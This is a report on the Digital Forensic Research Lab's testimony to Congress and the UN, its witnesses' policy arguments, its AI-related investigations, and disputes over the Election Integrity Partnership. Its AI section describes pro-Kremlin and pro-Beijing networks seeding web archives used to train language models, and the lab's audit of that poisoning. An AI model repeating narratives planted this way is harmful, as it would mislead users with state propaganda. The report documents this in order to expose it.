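# The Digital Forensic Research Lab's congressional testimony and policy work on disinformation and AI

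## What DFRLab is and where it has given evidence

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is a research group within the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, DC. Its staff investigate online influence campaigns and argue for rules on the platforms that carry them. Much of their work concerns disinformation, meaning false or misleading material spread to deceive, and foreign influence operations, meaning coordinated and usually covert efforts by or for one state to shape opinion or politics in another. People from the lab have also presented their findings and proposals to the US Congress and the United Nations, though the public record confirms only a handful of occasions.

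The Atlantic Council started the lab in 2016. According to DFRLab's *Who We Are*, the founders wanted to analyse the disinformation around Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and to prove, by open-source methods, that Russia was present there. Open-source research uses material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, photographs and satellite images, so an outsider can in principle retrace the steps. By the Council's own count, the lab has carried out more than 1,000 investigations. In 2020 the lab was a founding partner of the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that tracked false claims about US voting.

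Graham Brookie has led the lab for most of its existence. He came from the Obama White House and the National Security Council, where he served longest as adviser to the president's top aide on homeland security and counterterrorism. He joined the lab as managing editor in May 2017, the Atlantic Council noted when it made him director. His current biography, DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*, lists him as the Council's vice president for technology programs and strategy and as senior director of the lab, which has more than three dozen staff in seventeen countries. Devin Chavira, who now holds the title of director, writes proposals, tracks funding opportunities and manages grants, according to DFRLab's *Devin Chavira*.

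Brookie's wider portfolio, the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, has five parts: DFRLab, the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Capacity Building Initiative and the Democracy + Tech Initiative. The Democracy + Tech Initiative began in 2019 as the lab's policy arm and was still part of the lab when its director testified to the Senate in 2021. The Council now lists it as a separate unit. The 2021 testimony therefore counts as DFRLab evidence, but whether testimony from the Initiative's director would count today is debatable.

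The lab's publications have recently moved towards AI. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab* page carried articles on a proposed slowdown in AI development, on whether Presidents Trump and Xi would agree to one, and on Russia's attempts to sell "sovereign AI" abroad. The lab's older work continues under some strain. In October 2024 investigators from Georgia's finance ministry raided the homes of two Council staff members, and Brookie addressed the raids in a statement on the same page. The lab also paused Digital Sherlocks, its training programme for open-source investigators, then announced the programme's return early in 2026, in what it called a "challenging time for our community".

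Two of the lab's best-known policy voices have left. The Atlantic Council's *Rose Jackson* lists her as the former director of the Democracy + Tech Initiative. DFRLab's *Rose Jackson* still lists her as director, but the Council's page describes her whole time there in the past tense, so the lab's page is probably out of date. Emerson Brooking, a writer on social media and war, joined as a resident fellow in March 2019, according to the Atlantic Council press release *Disinformation English*. He spent 2022 and 2023 on leave at the Pentagon, where he helped write the Defense Department's 2023 cyber strategy. DFRLab's *Emerson T. Brooking* now calls him a former resident senior fellow, although an older copy of his biography, the Atlantic Council's *Emerson T. Brooking*, lists him as still in the post. None of these pages gives a leaving date or a new employer for either.

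### How evidence reaches Congress

Invited testimony leaves the fullest record. Readers can see who spoke, for which organisation, and how the claims stood up to questioning. An expert invited by a committee files a written statement, summarises it aloud in a few minutes and then takes questions from members. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Global Influence and Interference Activities* (2023) followed this format, although the commission is a body that Congress created in 2000, not a committee of members. Its ten witnesses had seven minutes each. The published transcript contains their spoken remarks, their much longer prepared statements and the questions and answers for each of three panels. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Stand with Taiwan* (2025) also includes witness biographies and a "Truth in Testimony" form, the kind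 on which witnesses disclose funding relevant to the subject.

A statement for the record is a written submission whose author does not appear or answer questions. The 2023 transcript has four such statements, by five authors, in a separate section at the back. Nobody from DFRLab was among the witnesses or the authors, though Chinese influence campaigns are one of its subjects. Committees sometimes ask for these statements. Tripodi and Marwick (2023), in *CITAP Statement to the Jan 6 Select Committee*, called it an honour to have been asked by the House committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. The same committee received a submission from researchers at New America, another Washington think tank, which counted 32 other expert statements (New America, 2023).

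Publication of these submissions is uneven. Rothschild's *The Role of QAnon in the Events of January 6th and Beyond* (2022) is on the Government Publishing Office's official website. The DFRLab submission to the same committee, Holt's *Statement for the Record of Jared Holt* (2022), is available from Just Security, an online journal of law and policy that collected the expert statements. Both documents are good evidence of what their authors told the committee, but they don't show that any member read them.

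Private briefings leave almost no public record. An expert meets members of Congress or their aides behind closed doors, with no transcript or witness list, and the usual trace is a line in the organisation's own publicity. The Atlantic Council's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), for instance, credits the Council's Economic Statecraft Initiative with "a series of congressional testimonies and briefings" but gives no date, name or committee for any briefing. DFRLab has likewise cited "government testimonies and support" as a sign of its reach. The phrase could mean testimony by its staff or testimony in which officials cited its research, so it is too vague to establish that DFRLab staff testified on any particular occasion.

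Researchers can also work for a committee directly. Meghan Conroy was an investigator for the January 6 committee, and by January 2023, days after it dissolved, she was DFRLab's US research fellow. She told Hendrix (2023), in *Results of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, that the committee had hired her for a different job and then found that it lacked people to analyse social media data, so she took on that work. It included looking for posts that might have disappeared and following particular narratives from fringe sites into the mainstream. Her colleague Dean Jackson was an investigative analyst on the same inquiry, and the Atlantic Council's *Dean Jackson* page now lists him as a nonresident fellow of the lab. Neither account puts them at DFRLab while they were on the committee's staff, so the lab seems to have recruited people with committee experience rather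 than lent its own researchers to the inquiry.

Committee staff can shape an inquiry more than any outside statement, but much of their work never becomes public. Conroy's team helped to question social media executives, militia members and far-right influencers, and the committee released many of the transcripts. It did not release a memo of about 120 pages on the platforms' role, which Rolling Stone had reported on. Dean Jackson told Hendrix that the committee had chosen a story mostly about the former president and had treated the memo as supplementary. He worried that people might take the omission as clearing the companies. Jacob Glick, one of the committee's investigative lawyers, put more weight on the need for nine very different members to agree on one account in limited time. Readers can seldom tell which analyst was behind a given passage in the material that was released.

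### The appearances on record

The table gives the confirmed appearances by people who worked in or for the lab.

| Date | Person | Body | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Jakub Kalenský | Subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Invited testimony | Russian disinformation and European elections |
| 9 December 2021 | Rose Jackson | Senate Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband | Invited testimony | Algorithms and persuasive technology |
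| 30 March 2022 | Jared Holt | House January 6 committee | Statement for the record | Domestic extremism before and after the Capitol attack |
| Posted 28 February and 1 March 2024 | Konstantinos Komaitis | United Nations | Two statements | Global Digital Compact |

Whether Kalenský's testimony counts as DFRLab's is debatable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing page, *Russian Disinformation Attacks on Elections*, lists him with the Finnish investigative reporter Jessikka Aro and identifies him as a senior fellow of the Council's Eurasia Center, so he did not testify under the lab's name. He had earlier worked on the European Union's team against Russian disinformation. After he joined the Council in 2018, he divided his time between its Ukrainian Election Task Force and DFRLab, according to Aspen Institute Romania's *Jakub Kalenský*. Leaving him out would be pedantic, since he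 worked at the lab and testified on its subject.

Jackson is therefore the only person in the table who testified before a congressional committee as a DFRLab witness. She appeared with Jessica González of the advocacy group Free Press, Dean Eckles of the MIT Sloan School of Management and James Poulos of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. The lab's press release, DFRLab's *Democracy + Tech Initiative Director Rose Jackson Testifies to Senate* (2021), gives the hearing's title as "Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms". The closest the lab's congressional evidence has come to AI is recommender algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or advertisements a user sees.

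Holt's statement runs to six pages on Atlantic Council letterhead, with his January 2022 report on extremist groups after the Capitol attack as an appendix. He drew on the lab's daily monitoring of those groups online, which had begun several months before the 2020 election. The people he wrote about were Americans, whereas the lab was founded to study foreign campaigns. Holt has also left the lab, and the Atlantic Council's *Jared Holt* page lists him as a former resident fellow. Kalenský went to a European centre that studies hybrid threats, so everyone who gave Congress the evidence in the table has now left the lab.

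Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, was a nonresident fellow when he addressed the United Nations, and he was still writing for the Council in July 2026. He spoke while UN member states were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a framework on digital cooperation and AI governance that they adopted in September 2024. His first statement covered successes and lessons learned, and his second covered the opportunities the Compact offered. DFRLab itself is the source for both statements. The lab also published remarks that Jackson gave in June 2024 at a forum of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The table omits those remarks because they were a conference speech.

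### Brookie and the Council's other witnesses

There is no known record of Graham Brookie testifying at an open hearing of Congress. Searches for him as a witness before congressional committees and allied parliaments found nothing, though they did not cover the records of the European Parliament or the Canadian Parliament. His biography mentions no testimony either. This is some evidence that he gave none, because the lab posted Jackson's written testimony on her page, DFRLab's *Rose Jackson*. It is weak evidence, though, because a short biography can omit a lot. He may also have briefed members in private, which would leave no committee record. He should not be credited with testimony unless a hearing record naming him appears.

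Other Atlantic Council experts have testified on related subjects, and their testimony is easily misattributed to DFRLab. Melanie Hart testified in January 2025 as head of the Council's Global China Hub. She discussed China's "malign influence" and described the global information space as an active battlefield (*Melanie Hart testifies to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*). Valbona Zeneli, another Council expert who was not a DFRLab witness, testified in March 2026, most likely at the U.S. Helsinki Commission hearing published as *Responding to China's Infiltration and Coercion in Europe* (2026).

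Trey Herr is more closely connected to the lab. He testified at the House Science Committee's *SolarWinds and Beyond* (2021), a hearing on software supply chain security, as director of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative. The initiative now reports to Brookie but is still a separate programme with a different subject. Winnona DeSombre, who gave evidence on Chinese cyberwarfare, as reported by The Washington Times (2022), was also a cyber statecraft expert. Roberta Braga gave evidence to a UK parliamentary committee's inquiry into disinformation. She had spent five years at the Atlantic Council, but in its Latin America Center, and by then she ran her own institute.

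The Atlantic Council's website has a running list of testimony by its experts, but the list is incomplete and could be missing a DFRLab appearance. One version, with entries from January 2025 to August 2026, includes no DFRLab witness, but it also leaves out Zeneli's March 2026 testimony. Another version, covering early 2025, omits Hart, as well as two colleagues who testified that February and appear in the first version. Only the committees' own records would show whether a DFRLab appearance is missing.

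## What DFRLab's witnesses argued

The three people with ties to the lab who gave Congress evidence each blamed something different. Rose Jackson blamed the way platforms make money, Jakub Kalenský blamed the Russian state, and Jared Holt blamed an American movement that rejected the 2020 election result. Jackson made the broadest argument, and only she gave Congress a list of laws to pass.

### Jackson on the advertising business

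Jackson (2021), in *Written Testimony of Rose Jackson*, traced many online harms to a single business model, in which advertising depends on gathering personal data, sorting people into groups and targeting each person with the messages worth most to the seller. When a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could survive without charging its users, he replied, "Senator, we run ads." Jackson called this the heart of the issue, though she did not object to advertising as such.

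Jackson argued that platforms have a financial reason to collect all the personal data they can and to keep people using them, because advertisers value the data and longer use produces more of it. Investors add to this pressure because they value these companies mainly on advertising revenue and engagement, meaning how much people click, share and watch. She suggested that "one could argue" that companies therefore owe it to their shareholders to pursue engagement whatever the consequences. Companies build recommender algorithms and write moderation policies under the same pressure, and because outrage keeps people clicking, they go on showing outrageous material regardless of its effect on users.

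Jackson named three resulting harms. The first is the loss of privacy. Data brokers package personal information for any buyer, "whether a shoe company or a foreign intelligence agency", and US law allowed it. She imagined a bank whose algorithm combines a fitness tracker's records with data from a bar's loyalty scheme, decides that a customer is a depressed alcoholic and refuses a loan. The customer had only lost a watch and bought drinks for colleagues. The second harm is amplification. Targeting tools and recommender algorithms deliver dangerous messages to the people most susceptible to them. The third is the loss of the shared facts that a democracy needs. Her examples included a Russian hoax about a chemical accident in Louisiana and the use of Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The three harms are connected, because personal data makes the targeting possible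 and the targeting spreads falsehoods.

The weakest step in Jackson's argument is the one from income to amplification. She cited three academic studies for it, but her fellow witness Dean Eckles, a former Facebook scientist, gave evidence that questioned it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), the published record of the hearing, he described a leaked Facebook experiment in which a reverse-chronological feed earned more money than the company's ranked feed, though it also did other harm. If so, Facebook wasn't ranking posts for income alone. Eckles added that WhatsApp had helped people to organise violence without ranking anything. His evidence leaves Jackson's case for privacy law intact, but it suggests that changing the algorithms would achieve less than her argument implies.

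Jackson saw two obstacles to reform. One was that officials make technology policy in isolation from one another. The Commerce Committee deals with privacy, the Judiciary Committees with competition, and the Intelligence Committees with foreign influence, and the executive branch divides the work similarly. Two days before she testified, a Senate Finance subcommittee held its own hearing on data brokers. She proposed a caucus of members, or an informal forum for their staff, so that committees working on the same companies would at least share information.

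The other obstacle was that companies know far more than anyone else about what happens on their platforms. Researchers like those at DFRLab can trace a manipulation campaign from public posts, but they can't see what the company doesn't disclose, and some terms of service forbid the research. The companies' knowledge is also incomplete, because they can't see across rival platforms and staff in one part of a business may not know what harms another part encourages.

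Jackson also called weak US rules a national security threat, for two reasons. The first was that foreign governments can buy Americans' data and use it to target them. She told the subcommittee's chairman, Ben Ray Luján, that Americans worry about surveillance by their own government but have left commercial data open, which she called "a giant backdoor for whoever wants to influence us". The second was that other countries would write the rules if the United States did not. China and Russia want an internet split along national lines, with each state free to control its own part, and they gain whenever democracies adopt conflicting laws. She pointed to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme to build digital infrastructure abroad, and to a contest between a Russian and an American to lead the UN's telecommunications agency.

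The first reason is more concrete, though her written testimony cites a magazine article for it and documents no specific purchase by a foreign service. The second assumes that other democracies would follow an American lead, although by her own account Europe was already well ahead.

### What she asked for

Jackson gave the senators five headline recommendations:

1. Congress should pass a comprehensive federal law on privacy and data protection.
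2. Congress should create and fund a bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to deal with privacy, data security and other online abuses.
3. Congress should pass laws on transparency and accountability that narrow the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows.
4. The White House should name one official to set a unified technology policy, at home and abroad.
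5. The administration should give technology policy a larger place in US diplomacy.

None of the five tells a platform which posts to remove. Privacy came first because Jackson thought it would weaken the incentive behind the other harms, and because most US companies already complied with Europe's data protection law and could extend the same protections to Americans. The FTC bureau was a matter of capacity. The agency had about 1,100 full-time staff, down from 1,746 in 1979, while Facebook alone had nearly 60,000. (The transcript of her spoken remarks has her asking for the bureau at the "FCC", the communications regulator, but her written text makes clear that she meant the FTC.)

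She also praised several bills. The Honest Ads Act would have extended the rules for political advertising on television and radio to the internet, and the Social Media DATA Act would have opened platforms' advertising records to researchers. Her main foreign model was the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), then a proposal. It would require platforms to explain their recommender algorithms, let users opt out of recommendations based on personal data, and share data with regulators and qualified researchers.

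She supported transparency but called it "a means, not an end" and complained that almost everyone in technology policy wanted it while few could define it. She warned that explaining why a user sees a post gives the user no control if the platform offers no way to change the settings. Similarly, if researchers receive endless data but no regulator can act on their findings, they will keep exposing problems without addressing the causes. In answers to written questions from Senator Kyrsten Sinema, she advised Congress to let a regulator set the data requirements and revise them as the technology changed, rather than fix a list in statute. She would give access to sensitive data only to researchers from registered non-profit organisations with proven expertise who publish their methods and results, and she would bar anyone who broke the terms of use.

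Jackson also cautioned against laws that could restrict legitimate speech. Britain and Canada were considering laws that would make companies monitor and remove loosely defined "harmful" content. Australia had already passed one, with a 24-hour deadline once someone flagged a post. Jackson argued that such laws lead companies to delete too much, because they fear liability and rely on automated filters that do little to reduce real harm. India had gone further and made companies' local staff criminally liable for refusing government takedown demands. She compared this with the threats Russia had used to make Google and Apple withdraw an opposition party's app. Critics later accused the lab of helping to censor Americans, although Jackson, its main witness, had told the Senate that such laws silence legitimate speech.

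### The senators' questions

Edward Markey pressed Jackson hardest. He had a bill to ban algorithms that discriminate by race, age, gender or disability, and he blamed the "young white men" who write them. He asked whether she agreed that the country needed a safety and effectiveness standard. When she began to reframe the question, he interrupted and asked it again. She accepted that people needed protection and that the harm was egregious, but said that much of the discrimination came from "the unthinking nature of the design of technology". Markey replied that people could also design technology to discriminate on purpose, and she conceded the point. He then asked Jessica González of Free Press about a ban, and she said yes. Jackson later gave a fuller answer in writing to Senator Raphael Warnock, saying that agencies should first apply existing civil rights laws online and that Congress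 should then fill any remaining gaps.

Jackson also resisted Amy Klobuchar's framing. When Klobuchar asked how companies design algorithms to keep people online, Jackson replied that exaggerating the power of algorithms could itself do harm. If officials came to think the software infallible, they might let it decide insurance premiums or prison sentences. Her point was sensible, though awkward for a hearing titled "Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms". She also said that when she ran a small technology company, she had felt unable to avoid buying advertising from Facebook and Google, which start-ups jokingly called a tax.

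Tammy Baldwin asked how far Facebook's algorithms had spread the misinformation that reached Wisconsin voters in 2016. Jackson offered no estimate. She said Facebook alone could not have stopped the campaign because it had run across several platforms. She then described the lab's part in the Election Integrity Partnership, which had worked with two universities, the Department of Homeland Security and the platforms during the 2020 election. She reported "decent success" and recommended clear, public moderation standards. No one at the hearing objected to this testimony, although the partnership later became central to the censorship charge.

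Richard Blumenthal asked why researchers needed a legal right to data. Jackson replied that researchers "chase the thing you have," so they study Facebook and Twitter, where they can get data, and neglect YouTube and Reddit, where they can't. James Poulos of the Claremont Institute answered that researchers also chase what they want to find. He feared that some would push platforms into a kind of predictive policing, tracing extremism back to ordinary opinions and suppressing those opinions.

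Jackson otherwise faced little hostile questioning. Only Democrats questioned her. The Republicans questioned Poulos and Eckles, and Mike Lee used his time with Eckles to argue that regulation entrenches the largest firms. Eckles agreed that Europe's privacy law seemed to have done so. This argument directly challenged Jackson's first recommendation, but nobody asked her to respond to it.

### Kalenský on Russian campaigns

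Two years earlier, in July 2019, Kalenský had made a very different argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He described a Russian campaign that began in earnest with the 2014 invasion of Ukraine and never stopped. State outlets such as RT and Sputnik put out a story, and supposedly independent websites repeat it. Social media accounts, officials and local politicians then pass it on, until it seems to come from many unrelated sources. Repetition makes the story familiar and so easier to believe. Often the aim is only to leave people unsure what is true. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Russian sources offered several contradictory explanations, and one poll found that 80 percent of Bulgarians did not believe Moscow was responsible.

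Kalenský's best-known evidence is a list of 16 European elections and referendums between 2014 and 2019, from the Scottish independence vote to the European Parliament elections. Abigail Spanberger, the subcommittee's vice chair, read most of it aloud. He compiled the list from other people's work, citing for each vote a news report or piece of research that had identified pro-Kremlin disinformation "to a greater or lesser degree", and he warned that it might be incomplete. He set no common threshold for what counted as a campaign, and his entries for Ukraine in 2014 and Bulgaria in 2015 cite the same newspaper article. The list is fair evidence that Russian activity was widespread, but it can't show how large any campaign was or whether it changed a result.

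When Jim Costa asked Kalenský how much the campaigns had affected the 2019 European elections, he replied that nobody had measured it. His former EU team had recorded twice as many cases of disinformation as in the same period of 2018, but that is a count of messages, and it also depends on how hard the team was looking. He wanted regular opinion polls, because without them governments were "just shooting in the dark". This lack of measurement is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same testimony, that the Kremlin was winning the information war.

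He recommended four responses: document the campaigns, warn the public, repair the weaknesses they exploit, and punish those responsible. Lithuania was his model for the first two. In 2017 a false story spread there that German soldiers had raped a girl. The armed forces had trained civil servants and local authorities to expect such stories, and they sent out a warning as soon as this one appeared. The first news reports therefore described a disinformation attack, and the rumour barely spread. To repair the weaknesses, he recommended teaching media literacy, though he expected that to take decades, and he wanted platforms to label known disinformation outlets much as governments label tobacco.

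He thought punishment mattered most, because the other measures help a country cope with an attack but give the attacker no reason to stop. He called for sanctions on Russian propagandists, only one of whom was then on the EU's list, and for Western companies to stop advertising on Russian state television. He also said governments should refuse press accreditation to outlets like RT and hold inquiries like Robert Mueller's into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. He argued that most of this needed no new law. The accreditation proposal was contentious even in Europe, where the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and a journalists' federation had criticised Estonia for refusing accreditation to such outlets.

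Kalenský also thought Americans focused too much on social media. He said many pensioners in his native Czech Republic got disinformation from chain emails. Jackson's programme would do little about those emails. The sanctions Kalenský proposed would not change the social media business model, which rewards outrage whether it comes from Americans or Russians.

### Holt on domestic extremists

In his March 2022 statement, Holt argued that people had openly planned the attack on the Capitol. Supporters of the "Stop the Steal" movement had held rallies every weekend after the election, where ordinary Trump voters stood beside members of violent groups. On 19 December 2020, Trump himself set a rally date for the first time. The lab then saw talk of travel plans and violence that "dwarfed" the talk around earlier rallies. The statement includes no post counts to support this comparison.

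Most of the 769 people charged by then had no known direct ties to an organised group. Holt concluded that groups such as the Proud Boys were accessories to a wider movement, and he urged the committee to reflect this in its account. He said that bans by the large platforms had disrupted the movement's organising for a time, but that supporters had regrouped on sites with looser rules. He added that national groups had split into local chapters, which turned up at protests over Covid-19 rules and school teaching. He warned that another leader or cause could bring out similar numbers, "possibly sooner rather than later", but he proposed no specific law.

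The move from foreign to domestic speech changes what a government may do. Kalenský's sanctions and accreditation bans make sense against agents of a foreign state. Holt was describing citizens, much of whose political speech the First Amendment protects. He also named serving politicians, including Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar, who had spoken at a white nationalist's conference. Such work was bound to look partisan to some, which made accuracy especially important. Holt made at least one error when he quoted the Republican National Committee as calling the attack "legitimate protest", since the article he cited gives the phrase as "legitimate political discourse".

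### From ranking posts to generating them

Jackson's hearing was about AI that selects material people have already made. Eckles explained that a platform's software predicts whether a user will click on a post, share it or value it, gives each prediction a weight and orders the feed by the result. Jackson also discussed algorithms that help decide loans and prison sentences. Generated content came up more clearly in 2019, when Daniel Fried, another Atlantic Council witness at Kalenský's hearing, predicted wholly fabricated videos that would look and sound exactly like a candidate.

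By 2026 the lab regularly investigated such material. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined a coordinated network of channels that covered the war in Ukraine with artificial presenters, invented headlines and scripts written by language models. On 2 January 2026 one of them, Expert News, falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The total of nearly two billion includes repeat views and does not measure how many people believed the videos. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) had described the same technique on a smaller scale in July 2025, identifying 42 channels that posed as Canadian news sources. Both cases fit Jackson's account fairly well, since channels like these exist to make money from attention.

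DFRLab has also studied propaganda aimed at AI models. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a study by researchers from the lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia articles, X posts and chatbot answers all cited the network as a source. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the lab audited Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. It found material there from Pravda and from Glassbridge, a group of sham news sites that promote Beijing's views. Developers filter their training data, so a page in the archive need not affect any model. The lab also reported signs that models had absorbed the material, but it called this evidence early. It judged that Pravda's operators almost certainly intend to influence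 chatbots.

The lab's work on China is so far a series of separate cases, which *Examining the Future of AI* lists. In January 2026 the lab reported that Chinese state media and fake accounts had used AI, memes and hashtags to promote a story of American decline after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February it returned to the Digital Silk Road, which Jackson had presented to the Senate mainly as a matter of cables and hardware, and described it as increasingly a channel for AI cooperation. In April it found Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts linked to China, targeting the Tibetan parliament-in-exile's elections with "growing sophistication but limited reach".

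A fuller report on China's use of AI to extend its media reach was due on 7 December 2026, and there was no sign of it by 5 December. The Atlantic Council's event page *Examining China’s narrative infrastructure and global influence*, updated on 3 December, described a planned discussion of how that infrastructure shapes global information and how governments might respond, but included no findings.

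## The charge of censorship and the replies

Critics accuse DFRLab of helping the federal government to suppress lawful speech by Americans. The First Amendment bars officials from censoring citizens or getting private parties to do it for them. The critics say that officials backed researchers who flagged unwelcome posts, and that platforms had good reason to listen because politicians kept threatening to repeal Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If they are right, officials could have had posts removed without ordering it.

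Michael Shellenberger, a journalist, made the fullest version of this case to a House panel on 9 March 2023. In *The Censorship Industrial Complex* (Shellenberger, 2023), he urged Congress to cut off the researchers' funding, require instant reporting of officials' contacts with platforms about moderation, and narrow Section 230. He also opposed a bill that would give vetted researchers access to platform data, an idea similar to what Jackson had asked the Senate for. He argued that the bill would strengthen the people he was criticising, because journalists and ordinary citizens would get no direct access. He accepted that platforms may moderate as they choose and that governments may dispute false claims. He also said he did not know how much of the activity was coordinated beyond what he could document.

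### What the critics say about the lab

Shellenberger ranked DFRLab among the world's most "influential full-time censorship institutions". His main example was DisinfoPortal, a website the lab created in June 2018 with the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, and 23 other organisations. He said its purpose was to censor election stories before the 2019 European votes, but he named no post that was removed because of it. He noted that Facebook had made the Atlantic Council an official partner against disinformation in 2018. He also claimed that the lab and three other groups had "inadequately-disclosed ties" to the Defense Department, the CIA and other intelligence agencies. His entry on Brookie lists only Brookie's job and time on Obama's National Security Council.

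Shellenberger's most specific charge concerns Ben Nimmo, whom he called the lab's "technical lead for censorship". In 2018 Nimmo publicly identified an anonymous Twitter account, Ian56, as a Russian disinformation bot. According to Shellenberger, the account belonged to a real person with anti-war views, and someone then reported it to the British government. Shellenberger also quoted an unnamed insider, who claimed that when "DFR" or similar groups identified a threat, others in their network might report the account en masse, even if its story was broadly true. That would be far worse than a mistaken identification, but the insider gave no example.

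Two of the most damaging episodes in the testimony involve other organisations, and Shellenberger did not connect DFRLab to either. New Knowledge, a research company, worked on a scheme to make it look as if Russian bots supported a Republican Senate candidate in Alabama. Hamilton 68, an online dashboard, counted ordinary conservatives as part of a Russian campaign.

Critics at the later hearings mostly attacked the Election Integrity Partnership as a whole. At a hearing on 11 May 2023, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Censorship Laundering* (2023), the chairman, Dan Bishop, accused the government of helping to create the partnership to do what the government could not do itself. He played a video of Alex Stamos, the partnership's leader, explaining that it would "fill the gap of the things that the Government could not do". Bishop's opening statement did not name DFRLab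 or the Atlantic Council. Weingarten (2023), a journalist who testified that day, made a similar accusation against federal agencies, technology companies and "often government-coordinated and government-funded" organisations. A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee returned to the theme in April 2025 at a hearing on the State Department.

The best evidence against the lab itself is an email Brookie wrote on 31 July 2020. According to Fox News, he wrote that "we just set up an election integrity partnership at the request of DHS/CISA", referring to the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. He added that the partners were in weekly contact to discuss disinformation. Critics can reasonably point out that one of the founders described the arrangement this way at the time, before anyone had sued him over it.

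### How a post reached a platform

The Election Integrity Partnership gave a different account of its origins in its final report, which said the idea came from four students whom Stanford had funded to volunteer at CISA. No federal agency had a clear mandate to correct false claims about voting, especially those made by Americans, which the First Amendment largely protects. The students took the idea to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that Stamos ran. Stanford held the first discussion on 23 June 2020, the founders presented the plan to CISA on 9 July, and the coalition formed on 26 July. The other partners were DFRLab, the University of Washington and Graphika, a company that analyses social media.

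The report describes CISA as consulted, whereas Brookie said it requested the group. He may have been speaking loosely, but nothing in the report rules out his version. CISA's messages to the founders in June and July 2020 would settle the question, especially any sent before the students' approach. Even if CISA did request the group, that would not show that officials chose which posts it flagged.

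Stamos described one case in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Alexander Stamos* (2023). In October 2020 a member of Kentucky's elections board noticed a Facebook page posing as the board's own. The member emailed a non-profit service that shares security information among election officials, and the service opened a case file in the partnership's system. A Stanford student found a related website and Twitter account and traced the site to a marketing executive who had supported a losing Democratic candidate. The partnership reported the accounts, and the platforms removed them for impersonation. The partnership then sent its findings back for the Kentucky board.

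The partnership's own analysts filed about four in five tickets, ADN America reported, and the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that ran the service in the Kentucky case, filed 16 percent. The State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), which countered foreign propaganda, also filed some. Civil society groups such as the NAACP and Common Cause could send tips. Stamos told the committee that the partnership had invited the Republican National Committee to take part but got no response.

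Each ticket then went through up to three stages of assessment. Junior analysts checked whether it concerned the election process, looked for an existing fact-check and judged its urgency. Senior analysts from all four partners traced where the claim had started and how it was spreading. Managers from each partner approved messages to outsiders. If a post appeared to break a platform's published rules, an analyst or manager added the company's representative to the ticket. The company decided whether to remove the post, label it, limit its spread or leave it alone.

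DFRLab contributed 15 of the coalition's roughly 120 people, and Brookie and Brooking led its team. Every partner supplied senior analysts and managers, so the lab had a say in which posts the coalition flagged to the platforms. The usual figures on flagged posts cover the whole coalition, so they don't show how many came from DFRLab.

### The figures and the partners' replies

Critics often cite the figure of 22 million tweets. Shellenberger testified that the partnership said it had censored that many with "misinformation" labels. Stamos called this false, because the partnership had no power to label anything. The figure was the partnership's estimate, made after the project ended, of all the tweets that mentioned the rumours it had studied, so it could include tweets that no one had reported.

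Nina Jankowicz, who in 2022 briefly led a Homeland Security board on disinformation that critics also accused of censorship, gave a much smaller number at the April 2025 hearing. Jankowicz (2025) said in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* that researchers thought 2,890 tweets had broken Twitter's rules. Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of them and labelled, restricted or removed the rest, about a thousand tweets. Her source was the Stanford Internet Observatory, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but critics have not produced their own count of flagged tweets.

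A thousand tweets is far from mass censorship, but it is not negligible. Some 72 percent of the partnership's tickets concerned claims that delegitimised the election results, rather than false voting dates or attempts to intimidate voters. Bishop did not object to removing wrong polling locations, but an allegation of fraud is usually lawful political speech even when it is false. Analysts also found an outside fact-check for only about 42 percent of the tickets within their remit. The partnership explained that some claims were too new or too vague to check and that others were incitements to violence, which nobody can fact-check. Still, its analysts often judged whether a post broke a platform's rules without an outside ruling on whether it was true. Jackson had warned that vague laws lead companies to remove too much, and a flag from a well-connected research group could have a similar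 but milder effect.

Stamos gave a transcribed interview on 23 June 2023, after committee staff reminded him that he could be prosecuted for knowingly false answers. He denied that the partnership had created blacklists. He said that its list of the top spreaders of false claims came from an analysis done after the election, and that Stanford's staff had flagged falsehoods that helped either party. However, the final report does not suggest an even balance, since it identified right-leaning influencers as the people who had turned isolated stories into a narrative of a stolen election. That may simply reflect who was making such claims in 2020.

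Kate Starbird, who leads the University of Washington's disinformation research, had answered the same committee's questions on 6 June (House Judiciary Committee, *Interview of Kate Starbird*, 2023). Shellenberger says she acknowledged that the work shifted from fake foreign accounts to real American ones between 2016 and 2020. Holt's evidence to the January 6 committee reflected the same shift.

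Each side accuses the other of misusing the interviews. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* argued that Stamos had played down Homeland Security's role. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023) complained to Jim Jordan, the committee's Republican chairman, that his lawyers appeared to have quoted the interviews selectively in a court brief.

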